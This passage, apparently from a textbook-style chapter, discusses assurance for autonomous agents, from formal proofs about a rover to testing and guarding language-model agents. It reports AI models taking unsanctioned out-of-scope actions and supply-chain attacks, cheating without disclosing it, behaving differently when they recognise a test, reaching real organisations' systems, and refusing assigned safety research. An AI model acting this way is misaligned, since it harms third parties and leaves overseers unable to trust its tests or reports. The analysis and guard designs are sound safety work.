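Csmith found problems in later versions of CompCert. A comment on Regehr's *Trust, But Verify* mentions that after a new integer type was added, some cases were missing, and the compiler stopped with an internal error when it reached them. A compiler that stops hasn't produced wrong code, so a guarantee about the code it produces can still hold. The goal-selecting agent's contract is stricter because "eventually" requires an answer, so an agent that stopped with an error on a red reading would violate it.

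These studies support using proof where it applies. In both, a long and determined search found no bugs in the verified core. But neither study gives a value for $P_B$, because three distributed systems and one compiler are too small a sample, and expert teams built all of them.

### Using several methods together

A proof often covers every input of a simplified model, whereas a test runs the real code on only a few inputs. Cardoso and colleagues therefore conclude that using several methods on each component justifies more confidence than using one.

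The Jackal's Dafny agent is a good candidate for combining proof with testing, because someone has to rewrite it by hand before it can run on the robot. An engineer could run both versions on all 638,976 possible inputs and compare the outputs. This would check for mistakes in the rewriting, which the proof of the agent's logic doesn't cover.

It is harder to say how much more confidence a combination of methods justifies. In *Verification for space robotics*, Cardoso, Farrell and colleagues try out a simple score for a rover with four components. They count how many of three kinds of method (testing, simulation-based testing and formal methods) suit each component. They find nine suitable pairings out of 12, which gives the system a confidence measure of 75%.

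The score is a count of ticks, not a probability. The vision component has only one tick, and adding a fifth component with three ticks would raise the score to 80% without improving the vision component. The agent gets its tick for formal methods whether the model checker explored one scenario or every possible input. Cardoso and colleagues present the score as a first attempt and plan to investigate it further.

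Methods based on the same faulty specification miss the same faults. The Jackal's contract sends the rover to the exit after an orange reading, though the rover's requirements don't, and the AJPF properties, the Dafny postconditions and the runtime monitor all follow the contract. An agent that wrongly abandons its mission at an orange waypoint would satisfy all three, and their agreement would look like strong evidence that the agent is correct. In Littlewood and Rushby's formula, this fault belongs in $C$, and more checking against the same contract does not reduce $C$.

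Littlewood and Rushby describe a 2005 incident in which two engines of an Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London stopped because their tanks were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. Two computers managed the fuel, and the one judged healthier controlled the pumps. Both had known faults, and the one in control produced correct commands but couldn't send them. A separate device monitored the fuel levels, but the aircraft's warning computer ignored it unless both fuel computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby trace the incident to a mistaken idea of how to judge a computer's health, which appeared in the requirements of more than one component.

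They recommend that monitors check safety properties of the whole system, such as a minimum amount of fuel in each tank, rather than the requirements of a single component. A monitor for the Jackal could raise an alarm if the rover stays in red radiation for more than a few minutes. Its author would work from the operators' safety requirements without looking at the agent's contract. Scenarios can be independent of the contract in the same way if the operators write them and decide what the rover should do in each. Even a few such scenarios might reveal the disagreement about orange radiation.

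### What certifiers accept

Certifiers of real machines are wary of claims that the probability of failure is very low. Littlewood and Rushby report that British assessors commonly refuse to accept a failure probability below about $10^{-4}$ or $10^{-5}$ for any system, whatever the evidence. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* quotes a standard that gives no guidance on predicting reliability from measures of the development process, because the available methods "did not provide results in which confidence can be placed". IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-related electronics, highly recommends probabilistic testing at its most demanding level but acknowledges that ultra-high reliability is difficult to demonstrate this way.

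In aviation, software developed to the stricter levels of the guideline DO-178B may be used where the required failure rate is as low as $10^{-9}$ per hour, though no test could confirm such a rate. Littlewood and Rushby think the guideline makes most sense as a way of collecting evidence that the software is perfect. DO-178C, the successor to DO-178B, has a supplement on formal methods called DO-333, which lets developers replace some reviews and tests with formal analysis. They must justify the method and the assumptions behind each analysis, and they must still run some tests on the computer the aircraft will use.

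Regulators of automated driving rely more on scenarios. The United Nations' assessment method combines a catalogue of traffic scenarios with simulation, tests on tracks and public roads, an audit of the manufacturer, and monitoring of vehicles in service. The audit lets assessors ask how the manufacturer chose its scenarios and whether its simulator is realistic, which they can't learn from the pass rate alone.

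## When the decision-maker is a language model

The rescue rover's designers could replace its goal-selecting agent with a language model, a neural network trained on large amounts of text. They would describe the hot spots and the battery in words and ask the model where the rover should go next. Developers already build office and programming agents this way, using a language model to choose the next tool, for instance to send an email or run code.

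The proof about the rover's loop worked because the program was a few lines long and one invariant described every pass through it. A language model has billions of parameters, and nobody knows how to write a comparable invariant for its choice of goals. Its input is text, so heats of 8 and 5 can arrive in countless wordings, mixed with messages from survivors or instructions from strangers. Testing 13 orderings covered every map with three locations for a program that only compares heats, but it may not be enough for a language model, which might also react to the name of a room.

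A language model's output usually varies between runs of the same scenario, because the software picks each word partly at random. Repeating a scenario therefore adds evidence, which it did not do with the earlier agents, but only about that scenario. A hundred runs in each of three scenarios give good estimates of the three failure rates but almost no information about the rate in a fourth scenario.

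The contract is usually prose, which can leave important cases open. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 test runs in which agents had live internet access but were supposed to attack only a simulated network. According to OpenAI, whose model GPT-5.6 Sol carried out two unsanctioned actions, the prompt listed the networks in scope and several systems out of scope. The prompt didn't explain how the agents were allowed to use the internet, which AISI considers a possible contributing cause. A formal contract would have had to classify every address as in or out of scope.

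Even counting failures takes interpretation. AISI defines cheating as an out-of-scope or explicitly disallowed action that reaches the goal by a shortcut the task wasn't meant to permit, so someone has to decide what the task was meant to permit. Every model AISI tested for cheating attempted it, and the models didn't reliably report it when asked.

A language model has no program we can prove correct and no formula to prove about it, so most of the evidence comes from scenarios. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues had four models work as coding assistants in an AI laboratory and looked for sabotage of safety research. They confirmed none, but two of the models frequently refused to take part in the research. A model that refuses the work can't sabotage it, so those runs pass vacuously, like the Jackal properties whose conditions never occurred. Only the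 runs in which a model did the work are evidence that it works honestly.

### What a rate of 29.2% covers

In September 2026, AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. A supply-chain attack tampers with software that other people will install. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), GPT-5.5 never completed an attack, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of its runs and Astra in 29.2%.

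The rate is an estimate for further runs of the same simulation with the same instructions and tools. It doesn't apply to the product that customers use, because AISI had switched off the classifiers that normally block such activity. It also doesn't apply to ordinary office work, which seldom gives a model a reason to attack anything.

The attack rate may depend heavily on details of the scenario. Astra often asked for permission before attacking and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement, which it sometimes took as approval. A human supervisor would probably have refused, which might have lowered the rate. Astra still occasionally completed an attack on simulated internet targets after AISI rewrote the instructions to put only the listed local systems in scope, so vague instructions don't fully explain the attacks.

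The comparison between models is also specific to the simulation. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra was safer overall than GPT-5.6 Sol in the company's own evaluations. Both rankings can be right, because the two sets of scenarios tempt the models in different ways.

The zero for GPT-5.5 is weaker evidence than it looks. If all three models had the same number of runs, that number was at least 48, since no smaller number gives both 29.2% and 6.3%. With 48 runs and no attacks, the 95% upper limit on GPT-5.5's attack rate would be 6%, about the same as the rate measured for Sol.

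A single failure in a chosen scenario is enough to refute a contract that is supposed to hold in general. If that contract included "never attack anything out of scope", AISI's runs show that Astra without its classifiers doesn't meet it. The runs don't show how often it would fail elsewhere, and AISI concludes only that the model might attempt the same behaviour outside a simulation.

### Tests that the model recognises

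AISI names simulation awareness as the main limitation of its results. A model that detects signs of a simulation may behave differently from one that treats its actions as real. It might behave better because it is being tested, which would lower the rate, or attack more freely because nobody can get hurt, which would raise it.

Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, and OpenAI found in September 2025 that evaluation awareness rose from 2% to 20.6% during one experimental training run. To see what this does to a test result, let $a$ be the share of test runs in which the model recognises the test. Let $f_T$ be its failure rate in those runs and $f_U$ its failure rate in the others. The test measures

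$$f = a f_T + (1-a) f_U$$

but if the model takes its work for real once it is in use, the engineers need $f_U$. Suppose it never fails when it recognises a test. Then $f_T$ is zero and

$$f_U = \frac{f}{1-a}$$

If $a$ is 20.6%, the true rate is 1.26 times the measured one. If the model passes 300 random scenarios, only about 238 count, which raises the 95% upper limit from 1.0% to 1.25%. If awareness were 90%, only 30 would count and the limit would be 9.5%.

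The correction of a quarter assumes that whether the model recognises a test is unrelated to the scenario's content, which is probably false. Testers build some scenarios around an opportunity to break a rule, and these may be the easiest to recognise. Suppose a fifth of the scenarios contain such an opportunity, and the model recognises exactly that fifth and behaves well in them. Every time it could have broken a rule, it knew it was being watched. The result would then contain no information about $f_U$ in scenarios where the model has an opportunity to break a rule.

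Nobody can measure $a$ with certainty either. Researchers can look for remarks about testing in the reasoning that a model writes before it acts, but a model might recognise a test without mentioning it there, just as AISI found that models often cheated without mentioning it. The figure also changed tenfold within a single training run, so a value measured for one version of a model is a poor guide to the next.

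Nothing like this happens with the Jackal's agent, because it receives the same percepts from a test environment as from a real sensor and its plans contain no condition that distinguishes the two. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) acknowledges that observing no failures doesn't establish reliability across settings, and says this result should be weighed alongside the findings on evaluation awareness.

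### Real systems mistaken for a test

A model can also make the opposite mistake and treat a real system as part of a test. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) disclosed that Claude, the company's language model, had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations during tests. The prompts had described the environment as a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the firm that supplied the environment had left the connection open. Claude treated the real systems it reached as part of the exercise.

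Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs and found six in which this happened, or about one in 23,500. This rate is not an estimate of how often Claude would do this on an open network, because the total includes every run in which Claude could have obtained internet access, whether or not it had trouble with its simulated target and looked elsewhere.

In contract terms, the assumption was false. Anthropic therefore regards the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the model's alignment, meaning its pursuit of the goals its developers intended. That is reasonable for most of the runs, but the models reacted differently to signs that the targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised this in all four of its runs and carried on. Claude Mythos 5 considered the possibility but concluded again that it was in a simulation. An internal research model concluded that its target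 was real and stopped. Anthropic warns against drawing firm conclusions from three isolated incidents.

Checking the connections before the runs and watching the logs during them could have exposed the false assumption, as a robot's assumption monitor can.

A wrong assumption can also change what a result means without harming anyone. In December 2026, two OpenAI models took over a simulated company network that AISI had built with strong defences. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 of its completed runs. But a setup error had given the models more initial access to internal systems than AISI intended. The result therefore applies to an attacker who already has that access, and does not show whether the models could have gained it from outside. Help Net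 Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists other conditions, including that no human defenders were watching the network.

### Rules that stop an action

Since nobody can prove much about the model, many researchers put a small program between the model and its tools. This guard checks each action the model proposes and either allows or blocks it. Unlike the model, the guard can be short and predictable.

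*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) presents a language for writing such rules. Each rule has a trigger, a check and an enforcement. In the paper's example, the trigger is a bank transfer, the check is whether the recipient is outside the family, and the enforcement is to ask the user for confirmation. A rule can also stop the agent, carry out an action chosen in advance, or have the model reconsider. Having the model reconsider guarantees little, because the decision is still the model's.

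They tested the rules on three kinds of agent:

| Agent | Rules written by people | Rules written by OpenAI's o1 model |
|---|---|---|
| Writes and runs code | Flagged 333 of 422 programs | Caught 87.26% of risky cases |
| Controls a household robot | No hazardous task completed, in ten categories | 95.56% precision, 70.96% recall |
| Drives a car | Prevented violations in all 8 scenarios | Prevented violations in 5 of 8 |

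The 422 programs include 58 from two categories in which the code turned out not to contain the intended flaw. The rules flagged 333 of the other 364, or 91%. Of the 31 they missed, 22 were in one category. People who inspected the flagged programs judged 58 of them harmless.

For the household robot, precision is the share of blocked tasks that were hazardous, and recall is the share of hazardous tasks that the rules blocked. The o1 rules had a recall of 70.96%, so they let through almost three hazardous tasks in ten. Wang and colleagues also describe the 95.56% precision as the share of risky cases caught, which can't be right if that recall figure is correct. One rule failed to stop the robot from putting a kettle full of wine on the stove. Another banned pouring altogether, which would have stopped the robot from watering a plant.

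The hand-written rules interfered little with safe tasks. The robot completed 54.26% of them with the rules and 58.62% without, and evaluating a rule took one to three milliseconds. But all these figures again come from scenarios, and the people who wrote the rules for code worked from the benchmark's own descriptions of the risks. Wang and colleagues define precisely what a rule does when it applies, but they don't prove that a set of rules catches every hazard.

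### Proving the guard's program

Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues (2025), in *VeriGuard*, add a proof. A user describes a restriction in plain language, and a language model turns it into a short Python program, the policy, together with conditions that the policy should satisfy. Automatic tests catch simple mistakes. A program verifier called Nagini then tries to prove

$$\{C_{\textit{pre}}\}\; p\; \{C_{\textit{post}}\}$$

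which means that the policy $p$, started with its precondition true, finishes with its postcondition true. If the proof fails, the language model receives the error and revises its work, up to a fixed number of attempts.

The researchers tried the guard on Agent Security Bench, a collection of attempts to hijack agents, for instance through malicious text in their instructions or memory. They compared it with a simpler guard in which a language model judges each action directly. Both reduced the success rate of the attacks to zero, but VeriGuard interfered less with the agents' legitimate work:

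| Model | Attacks that succeed without a guard | Tasks completed with the judging model | Tasks completed with VeriGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 51.9% | 40.2% | 63.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 52.1% | 51.5% | 67.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 63.7% | 44.6% | 57.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 49.9% | 68.3% | 85.1% |

The proof covers inputs that aren't in the benchmark, and these numbers don't measure that benefit. When Miculicich and colleagues added the parts of VeriGuard one at a time, attack success reached zero before the formal verification step, which left no further reduction to measure.

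It covers only the policy, though. Before the policy can run, VeriGuard has to extract the policy's arguments from the agent's text, and it uses a language model to do this. The instructions for writing policies include an example in which the text names one recipient by email address and another only as "Dona Jhonson". The extracted list contains an address for both, so the model has supplied the second one itself. If the agent then wrote to a different Dona, even a correct policy would have approved the wrong address.

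On Mind2Web-SC, a test of whether agents respect limits on what each user may do online, VeriGuard caught 99% of violations with two of the three models tried and 100% with the third. A guard with a verification step can therefore still miss violations, whether the mistake is in the extraction, the conditions or the policy.

Several designs make the guard depend less on a model's interpretation. *NOMOS* (2026) compiles written policies into checks that use only facts from real tool results and the user's messages, never the model's own claims. These checks run in microseconds without a language model. *ActGov* (2026) reduces each proposed action to a small record and runs the tool if and only if the policy allows that record, so the guard doesn't interpret the whole conversation.

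### Guarantees for any sequence of actions

Let $h$ be everything that has happened so far, $a$ the action the model proposes and $r(h,a)$ the record that the guard examines. A guard of this kind guarantees

$$\forall h, a \cdot \textit{executed}(h,a) \Rightarrow \textit{allowed}(r(h,a))$$

The formula has no condition on the model. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) makes this explicit by treating the agent as an untrusted component that may attempt any action. In the satellite checks, the over-approximating test environment could report anything at any time, and the language model now takes its place. Evaluation awareness makes no difference, because the guarantee doesn't depend on how the model behaved in a test.

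Whether an action is harmful can depend on what the agent did before it. Sending an email is normally fine, but sending one to an outsider after reading confidential files may not be. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* therefore tracks which messages and tool results influenced each action. One of its policies blocks an action if it would send sensitive information to an external recipient and was influenced by an untrusted source.

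*Tether* (2026) proves properties of such policies over sequences of any length, using induction in Lean 4, a language for machine-checked proofs. The general pattern is the same as for the rover's loop. If $q_0$ is the guard's initial state and $\delta(q,a)$ its state after action $a$, the proof needs an invariant *Inv* with

$$\textit{Inv}(q_0) \quad\text{and}\quad \forall q, a \cdot \textit{Inv}(q) \wedge \textit{allowed}(q,a) \Rightarrow \textit{Inv}(\delta(q,a))$$

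The invariant could be that no secret data has entered the agent's context, the text the model works from. The result then holds for any number of actions.

All of this applies only to actions that pass through the guard. In Anthropic's tests, the machines had a connection that neither the company nor its partner knew about, and a guard on the known tools might not have controlled it. The engineers need separate evidence that no path bypasses the guard.

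### Allowed goals and good goals

A guard that can only block actions can enforce prohibitions, but it can't make an agent do what it is required to do. When VeriGuard ended the whole task at the first sign of an attack, no attacks succeeded, but the agents completed no tasks. When it only reported the violation to the agent and had it replan, 11.9% of attacks succeeded. Combining this feedback with blocking the offending tool gave the best results.

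The guard has to take action itself to enforce a duty. For example, AgentSpec's rules for cars change the following distance when another vehicle comes within 10 metres. A guard on the rescue rover could similarly override the model and set the target to the charging position whenever the rover must recharge.

The guard could also enforce the rest of the rover's contract by comparing the heat at the model's chosen location with that at every other location in the goal set. But the guard would then have found the hottest location itself, so the designers wouldn't need the language model. They would use one for choices they can't reduce to a formula, such as whether to search the hottest room or the one where a neighbour heard shouting. For these choices, the guard can keep the rover out of a collapsed stairwell and make sure it has enough charge to return, if the map and the battery reading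 are right. The model still chooses the room, and the evidence that it chooses the right one comes from scenarios.

### The dispute over guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose proof-based assurance for AI systems in general. Their approach needs a world model, which describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings, and a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects. A verifier then produces a proof that anyone can check. With $W$ for the world model, $A$ for the AI system and $\varphi$ for the specification, a simplified version of the claim is

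$$W \parallel A \models \varphi$$

though the guarantee may also be a limit on the probability of violating $\varphi$.

The case for this approach gets stronger as models improve. A capable model may recognise tests or find actions that no tester thought of, and either can weaken the evidence from scenarios. A proof covers every action that the world model can represent, and it doesn't become harder to check just because the model is more capable.

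The main objection is that the difficulty lies in $W$ and $\varphi$, where the verifier can't help. A proof that a system won't harm anyone would need a definition of harm and a model of how people respond to what the system does. If the model leaves out a way of causing harm, the proof still succeeds. Littlewood and Strigini had the same worry about proofs of ordinary software in 1993, and it still applies to the recent guards. Miculicich and colleagues accept that their verification is only as sound as the user's check of the conditions the language model wrote. *NOMOS* warns that an enforcement layer without judgement will enforce a policy exactly as written, including its defects.

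One approach, used in recent guards, is to settle for a narrower guarantee. Their world model contains tool calls, results and labels such as "secret", and it allows for anything the agent might attempt, so nobody has to predict the agent or the people it deals with. Such a guard can enforce "No secret file goes to an outside address" if the labels are right, but it can't enforce "Nobody comes to harm".

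Another reply is that language models can now do much of the work. *Tether* has a model write the Lean proofs, and the model doesn't need to be trustworthy because Lean rejects any proof with a mistake. No such check exists for specifications. For example, o1 wrote a clear rule against pouring anything. The rule was wrong, but only someone who knew what the robot was for could tell.

*Tether* makes that judgement easier by letting users write short queries about a long policy, for example whether secret data can ever reach the agent's context. The language model looks for either a proof or a sequence of actions that breaks the property. A user still has to think of the right queries, but she can decide whether a query expresses what she wants much more easily than she could for a whole policy.
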